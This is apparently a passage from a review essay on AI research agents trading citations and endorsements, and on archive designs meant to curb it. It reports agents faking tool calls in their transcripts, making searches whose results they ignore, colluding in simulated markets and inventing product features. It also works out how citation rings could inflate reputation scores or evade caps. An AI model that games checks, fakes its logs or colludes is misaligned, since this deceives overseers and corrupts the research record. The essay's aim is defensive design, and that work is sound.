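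The easiest requirement to check is that the agent opened the source. The auditing instructions in *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) call for comparing every cited identifier with the agent's search log. *STAMP* (2026), a training method for search agents, discards citations to pages that never appeared in the agent's own search, but it accepts pages that appeared only in a list of results.

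Many current citations would fail a stricter test. In *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Luna had opened 95 of the 496 documents it cited and Claude Sonnet 5 had opened 34 of 1,458. Luna worked mostly from search excerpts, typically about 585 characters long.

Agents could satisfy the log by opening papers without using them. *Proof-of-Use* (Ma, Huang et al., 2025) reports this behaviour with search tools. When training rewarded correct formatting and correct answers, agents made some calls without using the results, and changing what the tool returned did not change their reasoning. Part of the paper's remedy is to alter the evidence and reward the agent if its judgement of that evidence changes accordingly. An archive could do the same by giving B a copy of A's paper with the main result reversed. If B still cited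 it for the same claim, the citation almost certainly did not depend on what the paper found.

**Supporting the claim.** A reward for citations should depend on whether the cited page supports the specific claim. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, tested 14 models and found that at least 94% of the links from the leading companies' models worked and over 80% led to relevant pages. The page supported the specific claim in only 39% to 77% of cases, depending on the model. A reward for working links and relevance would therefore go to many citations that don't support their claims.

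However, someone has to judge whether the evidence supports a claim, and automatic judges make mistakes. Singha Roy and colleagues used a language model to rate how far reports overstated their evidence, including cases where individual sources supported part of a claim. A human annotator agreed with about 62% of the model's judgements that a claim was materially overstated. An archive that used such a judge to train agents would penalise some reasonable citations, and the agents might adapt to the judge's quirks.

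A citation ring could exploit the way *DR Tulu* checks citations. Its judge rates whether all the passages cited for a claim, taken together, support it. If B cited A's paper alongside a strong one, both citations would get full marks because of the strong paper. To prevent this, the archive would have to check each citation separately.

A reward for citations would also have to limit padding. An agent in the game gives one verdict per episode, but an agent writing a paper chooses how many citations to include. If each accurate citation earned a point, B could earn twenty points by adding twenty that no reader needs. Rewarding the share of citations that pass would remove this incentive, though B might then avoid citing anything hard to verify.

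Successfully reproducing a paper's result is strong evidence for it, but a failed attempt often isn't strong evidence against it. In *RECLAIM*, Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026) asked four agents to reproduce the central results of 100 machine-learning papers. The best agent reproduced 41% of the papers released with code, data and trained weights. Without code, the best rate was 15%. Many failures were the agents' own fault, most commonly because they wrote the whole method without checking any part against the paper's numbers.

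Suppose that 80% of the archive's papers are sound, and that a rerun succeeds for 41% of the sound papers and 5% of the others. A successful rerun then raises the probability that a paper is sound from 80% to 97%, but a failed one lowers it only to 71%. The archive should therefore treat a failed rerun as missing evidence, not as proof that the paper is wrong.

Reruns may work better for narrower claims. In *AI-Driven Reproducibility and Analytical Robustness in Scientific Discovery* (2026), an agent using GPT-5.6 Sol reproduced 77.4% of 2,190 individual claims from 20 papers. Data problems caused about 60% of the failures, and the agent's own errors caused 11%. Rerunning every cited result would still take too much computing time. Some of the experiments in *RECLAIM* were allowed up to 96 hours on a high-end processor. An archive could require reruns only for the results that matter most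 to the citing paper.

The checks must also be independent of the agents they affect. If A and B could certify each other's reruns, they could approve them without looking, which would recreate the original problem. Salunkhe and colleagues graded reruns from logs and saved outputs instead of the agents' reports, and gave no points to an agent that copied the number from the paper. Luo and colleagues recommend signed tool outputs or logs that nobody can edit, because agents in the Hugging Face attack had faked tool calls in their own transcripts.

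### Favouring friends with sound work

In the payoff model, an agent gains 1 point from a returned citation and loses 0.1 for giving an undeserved one. A further 1-point penalty for unsupported citations raises the loss to 1.1, more than the agent gains from a returned one, so agents can't profit from trading such citations however often they meet. But if A's paper is sound, relevant and accurately cited, B still loses only 0.1 by citing it instead of C's better one, so the exchange can last as easily as before.

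Suppose B needs four references and finds ten papers that would pass every check, three of them by its partners. If B chose at random, it would cite 1.2 of its partners' papers on average. If it always cites all three, its partners receive 2.5 times as many citations from B as they would by chance, and an auditor who checks those citations one by one finds nothing wrong.

Language models can favour highly cited papers even when no agents are exchanging citations or endorsements. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) examined confirmed real references from ten models. The median cited paper had between 359 and 1,132 citations, depending on the model, compared with a median of 50 to 100 in the fields concerned. Removing invented references therefore does not remove this preference.

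A check for favouritism would have to establish which papers most deserved to be cited. *AutoResearch* (2026), a system that automates research, separates what its software can verify, such as whether code ran and produced the reported result, from scientific validity, which it cannot verify. Importance is even harder to verify, because a paper can be entirely correct and contribute very little.

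Language models may be poor judges of a paper's importance. In *How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?*, Lu, Luo and Yu (2026) had GPT-4o referee finance papers presented at conferences in 2024 and checked which of them appeared in the field's top three journals within two years. The model's scores for correctness and clarity helped predict publication, but its scores for originality and significance did not. Giving GPT-4o a guide that stressed importance made no difference, and GPT-5's scores for correctness, originality and significance showed the same pattern.

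Only about 18 of the 276 papers in the main analysis appeared in those journals, so the study could have missed a modest relationship. Publication is also an imperfect measure of importance, since editors have their own favourites and follow fashions. Still, the results give little reason to make the reward for citing a paper depend on a model's opinion of its significance.

An archive could require B to open several competing papers, including C's, before choosing one, and the log would prove that B had done so. But B could still claim that A's paper was more important, and the log could not show whether B believed it.

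## Scoring rules and institutions that make mutual praise less profitable

Agents can favour their partners' sound papers even when an archive checks the evidence behind citations. The archive's designers can reduce the benefit of this favouritism by giving some endorsements less weight, deciding which agents may endorse which, or rewarding something other than endorsements. Researchers have proposed all of these measures for communities of agents but have tested only a few, mostly in simulations of other problems.

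### Weighting endorsements by the endorser's record

An endorsement can count for more if the endorser has a good record. Johnson (2026), in *Deliberative Curation*, proposes this for a knowledge base that agents write and review together. Each agent has two running counts, $\alpha$ and $\beta$, which both start at 1. The first rises when reviewers accept the agent's contribution or when its vote matches the final decision. The second rises when reviewers reject a contribution, when the agent votes against the final decision, or when it receives a sanction. The agent's reputation is

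$$r = \frac{\alpha}{\alpha+\beta}.$$

A newcomer's score $r$ starts at 0.5, and an agent with eight good outcomes and two bad ones scores $9/12 = 0.75$. This score is called a beta reputation because $r$ is the mean of a beta distribution.

Raising reputation for votes that match the decision rewards conformity. Suppose a reviewer is 80% sure that a paper is wrong but thinks there is a 70% chance that the others will accept it. If its own vote is unlikely to change the result, voting to accept improves its reputation with probability 0.7, and an honest rejection does so with probability 0.3. This rule rewards accuracy only when the other reviewers are usually right. When they share a model and its blind spots, they can gain reputation by making the same mistake, while a reviewer that notices the mistake and votes against it does not. A ring with enough votes to settle some decisions would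 also gain, because its members' votes would match outcomes they had produced.

Johnson concedes that the argument that honest agents should end up with better reputations is circular, since it assumes that they already hold most of the voting weight. The protocol has some safeguards. An agent earns a bonus for taking part in the discussion, whichever side wins, and another for disputing an accepted item that reviewers then retract. In Johnson's simulation, everyone who approved an item that was later retracted also lost a lot of reputation. This penalty comes closest to rewarding correct votes, but it works only if somebody disputes the item.

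The simulation had 100 agents of seven types, all following fixed rules, with no language models. Some judged honestly, some approved everything, and some copied the voter with the highest reputation. When 40% of the agents judged honestly, 82.6% of the items the agents accepted were good, compared with 79.1% under a simple majority vote. When only 25% judged honestly, the figures were 80.7% and 74.0%.

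Hiding votes until the vote closed helped more than reputation did. When votes were visible, the share of good items fell by 8.2 points in the first case and 8.6 in the second, while removing the reputation weights lowered it by 3.2 and 6.9 points. Part of this follows from the design, because Johnson had programmed a tenth of the agents to copy any vote they could see. The simulation does not test vote rings, because the published descriptions of the seven types do not include vote trading and the protocol's sanctions were never used.

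Johnson also replayed 202,315 human ratings from Community Notes, the fact-checking programme on X. The protocol matched the programme's own decisions slightly more often than a majority vote did on notes with 5 to 15 ratings (99.5% against 98.0%), but less often on notes with more than 200 (95.0% against 98.2%). Reputation seems to help most when there are few judges, as with a new paper. Items with few judges are also the best targets for a ring, since a few friendly votes can decide the outcome.

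Hiding votes until voting ends stops agents from copying each other but not from trading votes. If the archive then publishes the votes, an agent can see who voted for it and return the favour. Keeping them secret permanently prevents an agent from confirming that its partner voted as promised, but it also prevents outside researchers from testing for reciprocity, as on Moltbook. An archive could instead show voters' names only to its auditors. Johnson leaves the choice to whoever runs the system.

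The protocol's default procedure may discourage mutual praise more than its voting rules do. It accepts a contribution if no agent objects within a few hours, so a favourable vote matters only if somebody has already objected. A ring could still agree not to object to its members' work, but it couldn't stop outsiders from objecting. Johnson did not simulate this procedure.

### How a closed pair multiplies its support

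Beta reputation ignores who gave the approval. Johnson therefore combines it with EigenTrust, an older method in which trust from a trusted agent counts for more. Let $C_{ij}$ be the share of agent $i$'s trust that goes to agent $j$, based on how often the two have agreed in reviews. The scores $t$ solve

$$t = (1-\epsilon)\,C^{\top} t + \epsilon\,p,$$

where $p$ lists the trust that agents start with. PageRank has the same form, with links or citations in place of trust, and its usual damping factor of 0.85 corresponds to $\epsilon = 0.15$. Holos's AgentRank is a similar score for agents.

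Suppose A and B each receive support $e$ from outside the pair. This includes their starting share and whatever credit outsiders' citations pass on. If A and B cite only each other, their scores are

$$s_A = e + 0.85\,s_B, \qquad s_B = e + 0.85\,s_A,$$

which gives each of them $e/(1-0.85)$, or about $6.7e$. If they cite only outsiders who return nothing, each has just $e$. The table gives A's score for every combination, in multiples of $e$.

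| | B cites only A | B cites only outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| A cites only B | 6.67 | 1 |
| A cites only outsiders | 1.85 | 1 |

In the earlier payoff model, a favour between individually rewarded agents was worthwhile only if the two were likely enough to meet again. Under a score meant to reward recognition by respected agents, it can be worthwhile immediately. If B already cites A, A raises its own score from 1.85 to 6.67 by citing B back, and citing B first does not lower A's score. Two strangers can therefore have a reason to cite each other after a single meeting, unless the damage to their papers outweighs the gain.

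The gain depends on the share of their citations that the two agents give each other. If each gives its partner half and gives the rest to outsiders who return nothing, their scores rise by a factor of $1/(1-0.425)$, or 1.74. If the share is a tenth, the factor is 1.09. An archive could therefore cap the share of its credit that an agent can pass to any other agent at 10%. But eleven agents that each cite the other ten equally would meet this limit and still get the full factor of 6.67. Without such a limit, three agents that each cite only the next in a circle also get the full factor, and a test for reciprocity would miss them.

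Lowering the damping factor weakens every ring. At 0.5, a closed pair only doubles its support. However, the score carries less information about who respects whom, because the credit that survives two steps along a chain of citations falls from 72% to 25%.

### Trusted starting points and caps on one model

A ring can only multiply support it already has, so it matters where that support comes from. In ordinary PageRank, every agent gets an equal starting share. With 100 agents, that is $0.15/100 = 0.0015$ each. Two agents that nobody else cites can each raise this to 0.01, the average score, by citing only each other. An operator that adds 100 fake accounts citing one another to this archive would hold half of all its credit.

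EigenTrust can prevent this by giving starting trust only to agents that administrators have vetted. Unknown accounts then start with zero trust, which remains zero when multiplied by 6.67, so a ring can't gain trust from fake accounts alone. But once a vetted agent cites A, the pair multiplies that support as before, so a ring can still exaggerate real recognition. In Johnson's protocol, every account keeps a small minimum weight whatever its EigenTrust score, and Johnson acknowledges that enough new accounts could outweigh the established ones.

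This protection also disadvantages honest newcomers. Five agents in a new field may cite each other because nobody else works on it. Like a ring, they have a score of zero until a trusted agent, or one connected to a trusted agent, cites them. After that, the formula multiplies their support just as it would a ring's, because it uses only the pattern of links. The administrators who choose the trusted agents also gain considerable influence over which fields receive attention.

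Another option is to limit the combined influence of agents that run on the same model. Suppose six of ten reviewers share a model and approve a paper, while four reviewers on four other models reject it. With equal votes, the paper passes by six to four. If each model is limited to two votes, it fails by four to two. The cap improves the decision if the six approved only because they share a taste, but it discards most of the best evidence if each of them reran the experiment on different data.

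*MiniRep* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested a system with such a cap, although for choosing answers, not for endorsements. Ten agents answered the same question, three of them under an attacker's control. The system scored each answer, adjusted the agents' reputations, limited each model's share of the influence and then combined the answers of seven agents. On competition mathematics, it was right 61.95% of the time under attack, against 54.37% for the best alternative, which used beta reputation. Without an attack, it was right 66.75% of the time, against 59.25%. On two of the four measures, however, it scored about two points below the best alternative without an attack.

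These results do not show the cap's own effect, because the main comparisons are between complete systems that differ in several ways. Zhang and colleagues also assume that a registry correctly records which model each agent runs on, but a dishonest operator would have a reason to lie about this.

Even a reliable cap would miss a ring whose members run on different models. In Cahyono's game, agents on different models often returned to accepting each other's unchecked work. A cap also would not remove shared taste. When Alemohammad and colleagues had models from different companies choose what to cite, the models largely preferred the same papers.

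### Who may endorse whom

If a judge never submits work of its own, applicants cannot review it favourably in return. *A Society of Researchers* describes Research City, a running system that separates judges from applicants. Asaria, Gandhi and Salomone (2026) built it to let thousands of research agents share a limited computing budget.

A human, called the mayor, announces a topic and a budget. Lead agents in the invited labs decide whether to apply, and three fixed judges score each proposal independently. One judges whether the method supports the claim, another whether the work is worth its cost, and the third whether it is worth the risk. Applicants and judges never exchange messages. Other agents, called skeptics, compete for money to repeat or refute funded work, and they have no contact with the agents they check. The system records their negative results as contributions, so skeptics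 can get credit without confirming a finding.

Separating the roles removes $b$, the benefit of a returned favour, from the judges' payoff in the model. This probably matters more than the ban on messages, since agents can exchange favours without talking. Applicants can still flatter the judges in another way, because they can learn what three fixed judges like.

A lead agent's reputation depends on whether its projects succeed. If the judges can see reputations, the design adds a lottery among proposals close to the funding line, so that early success doesn't decide all later outcomes. Suppose there is money for ten proposals and a strict ranking decides which get it. A friendly score that lifts a proposal from eleventh place to tenth then raises its chance of funding from 0% to 100%. If instead the top five get grants and the next ten draw lots for the other five, the same move leaves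 its chance at 50%.

However, moving from sixteenth to fifteenth place now gains 50 points, as does moving from sixth to fifth, and the average gain from moving up one place is unchanged. The lottery helps mainly because applicants who know roughly where they stand gain less from a small push in the middle, and because a proposal that a ring displaces from tenth place still has a chance. But it also rewards labs for entering many middling proposals, which is a real risk in Research City, where one small call drew nearly a hundred. Asaria and colleagues suggest an application fee or a limit on proposals per lab.

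By their count, some ten thousand agents have done research in the city, although only a few hundred can apply for grants. Labs have filed about 150 proposals, and a few tens were funded. Several labs that never exchanged a message tested the same claim about how to train language models more cheaply, and they did not all agree. Their disagreement is mildly encouraging, since agents that simply endorsed each other's findings would have agreed. But nobody outside the system has reviewed the papers, and nobody has compared the city with a similar population under other rules.

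Asaria and colleagues list collusion as an open problem, since pricing agents can coordinate without messages. They also report that an agent looked through the jobs running on the shared computers, mistook another lab's experiment for its own earlier work, and cited the results. Rules about who may review whom didn't prevent this because the agent got the results from the shared computers. The rules also don't stop lead agents from citing each other in the papers they present at the city's conferences, although citations do not seem to affect funding.

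Törnberg (2026), in *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI*, proposes choosing reviewers from different operators and, where possible, different model families. Using different operators matters because an operator that owned both the author and the reviewer would benefit from the reviewer's praise even if the author never returned it. Törnberg also proposes recording each review before its writer sees the others, the measure that helped most in Johnson's simulation.

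### Paying for checks instead of praise

A system can also reward agents for work that makes endorsements more reliable. *MACC* (Oyama, Sakurai and Kashima, 2026) proposes a shared board where agents would post models, settings and results. When one agent reproduced another's result under the same conditions, both would receive a reward. The submitter would have a reason to describe its work clearly, and other agents would have a reason to do the checking that science rarely rewards.

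The proposal includes no experiment, and its reward would favor false confirmations. Suppose each agent earns 1 point for a successful reproduction, and an honest attempt uses computing worth 0.3 points and succeeds 80% of the time. An honest checker nets 0.5 points on average. A checker that reports success without running anything gets the full point, and so does its partner. Unlike an approval in the peer-verification game, a false confirmation would reward both agents for the endorsement even if the result was wrong.

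Oyama and colleagues warn that submitters and checkers could collude, and say that defences may need more than incentives. Assigning checkers at random would help, especially in a large archive, as it does with rings of reviewers. Software could also rerun a sample of the confirmations. Paying checkers for failed reproductions as well would remove the reason to report success. But agents often fail to reproduce sound papers through their own mistakes, and some might stop trying.

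The plan to let software adjust the reward rule needs particular care because the software would learn from the reproductions recorded on the board. If many of those were false, it could learn to encourage whatever produced the most confirmations.

Törnberg proposes that operators earn credits for adequate reviews and editorial decisions and spend them on submissions, in proportion to the checking each submission needs. A harsh review would earn as much credit as a kind one, so the scheme would not directly reward praise, but it would reward speed. An agent that must write three reviews before it can submit a paper may write them carelessly, and careless reviews are often favourable because finding faults takes work.

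Törnberg warns of superficial reviews and collusion, and suggests that other agents review the reviews. If each paper needs three reviews, checking all of them would double the work from three tasks per paper to six. Checking one review in five would reduce the total to an average of 3.6. The checkers could also do favours for the reviewers, unless the archive assigns them at random or keeps the roles separate.

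How often reviews need checking may depend on how bad things have already become. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?*, model authors and reviewers who adapt to one another. Let $x$ be the share of authors who write mainly to get accepted, and $y$ the share of reviews that rely on superficial signs of quality. The advantage of writing for acceptance, compared with riskier exploratory work, is

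$$D_A = \alpha + \beta y,$$

and the advantage of superficial reviewing over careful reviewing is

$$D_R = \gamma + \kappa x.$$

Here $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are unrelated to the reputation counts above. $\beta$ is positive if superficial reviews favour papers written for acceptance, and $\kappa$ is positive if such papers add to the reviewers' workload. Each group gradually shifts towards the strategy with the higher payoff.

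With illustrative values of $\alpha = -0.2$, $\beta = 0.5$, $\gamma = -0.3$ and $\kappa = 0.6$, writing for acceptance is the better strategy for authors when more than 40% of reviews are superficial. Superficial reviewing is the better strategy for reviewers when more than half of authors write for acceptance. The community moves towards exploratory work and careful reviews if both shares start below these thresholds, but under the same rules it moves towards writing for acceptance and superficial reviews if both start above them.

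This explains why a weak reform can fail. Suppose 95% of authors write for acceptance and nearly all reviews are superficial. A reviewer then gains $-0.3 + 0.57 = 0.27$ by being superficial. A reward of 0.2 for careful reviewing leaves that advantage at 0.07, so nothing changes. A reward of 0.4 reverses the advantage, and reviews become more careful. Once fewer than 40% of reviews are superficial, the share of authors who write for acceptance begins to fall too. When that share drops below half, the archive can withdraw the reward and the improvement will last. An expected penalty of 0.4 for superficial reviews, for instance from audits, would have the same effect in these equations.

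Liu and colleagues derive such thresholds for audits and for rewards, but they have no data on actual reviewers, and their numerical examples use assumed values. The reviewers they consider write superficial reviews to save effort, not to return favours. If agents trade favourable reviews, the advantage of a superficial review would also include the favour expected in return, so the reward or penalty would have to be larger.

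### Written rules and enforced rules

The best experimental evidence that institutions can change how agents coordinate comes from a simulated market. In *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026), two language-model firms repeatedly decided how much of two products to make. Making more of a product lowered its price, so the firms could profit by dividing the market, each concentrating on one product. They could not message each other, but both saw past quantities, prices and profits.

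One group of firms played without special rules. A second group had a ban on collusion written into every prompt. For the third, software monitored the public quantities for signs of a divided market and imposed penalties on a published scale. The penalties began with a warning, rose to fines of 35%, 75% and then 100% of a round's profit, and could include suspension. Firms that returned to competing could earn relief. Each group had 90 runs, spread over three models and three pairs of different models.

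| | No rules | Written prohibition | Enforced rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Strong or severe collusion | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Average level, from 0 to 4 | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |

The average level fell under enforcement for all six combinations of models. The written prohibition lowered it from 3.20 to 2.40 for Grok-4 Fast but raised it from 2.93 to 3.60 for GPT-5 Mini.

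The software took action in 81 of the 90 runs and issued 427 fines, almost five per run, so the threat of penalties alone did not make firms compete from the start. The firms seem to have adjusted as they were caught. This fits the condition used by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues that the expected penalty must at least equal the gain from colluding.

The experiment can't separate the effect of the fines from the effect of the explanations that came with them. Every round, firms under enforcement read a notice with their status, the possible penalties and advice on how to recover, and no group received the notices without the penalties. The explanations may have mattered a great deal, since GPT-6-Luna changed its behaviour much more in Cahyono's game when a message named the violation than when it only lost points.

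*Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) supports the same conclusion with a simulated marketplace. Sellers under competitive pressure invented product features in 63% to 80% of listings, depending on the model, even when their prompts told them to be honest. They became much more honest when lying reduced their sales and a short note after each drop in their score prompted them to reconsider what might have caused it. Stating the reputation rule in the prompt did not produce the same self-correction in their reasoning.

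The market experiment may have missed some collusion, because the researchers scored it using the same two quantities that the software penalised, concentration and specialisation. A firm could have learned to stay below the limits while keeping prices high in some other way. The researchers acknowledge that firms might game fixed limits, and they have not yet tested larger markets or firms that can talk to each other.

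Applying such penalties to citations would be harder. In the market, the researchers could calculate what two competing firms would produce and measure the excess, but nobody can calculate how often A and B would cite each other if neither wanted anything in return. The nearest substitute is to measure how far reciprocity exceeds chance, and a penalty based on that would sometimes fall on honest specialists.

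Yang and colleagues faced a similar difficulty, because satisfied buyers sometimes complain by mistake. Their rule ignores complaints up to a level $\tau$ that honest sellers would normally receive. The loss of reputation is

$$P = c\,(1+\lambda r)\max(0,\,D-\tau),$$

where $D$ is the complaint rate and $r$ the seller's reputation. The term with $\lambda$ makes penalties heavier for trusted sellers, whose false claims attract fewer complaints. In the simulation, this rule spared honest sellers and protected buyers better than a penalty on every complaint.

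An archive could treat excess reciprocity in the same way and penalise only what exceeds a tolerated level. A limit of 0.15, about the excess in the physics citations, would leave unpenalised the two families of models in the earlier example, whose shared tastes alone produced 0.13, but also a ring that kept its excess at 0.14. The archive would also have to choose the right limit. Yang and colleagues estimate theirs from the sellers with the fewest complaints, which works only while nearly honest sellers are the largest group. If most agents in an archive already traded citations, a limit based on their usual behaviour would allow the trading.
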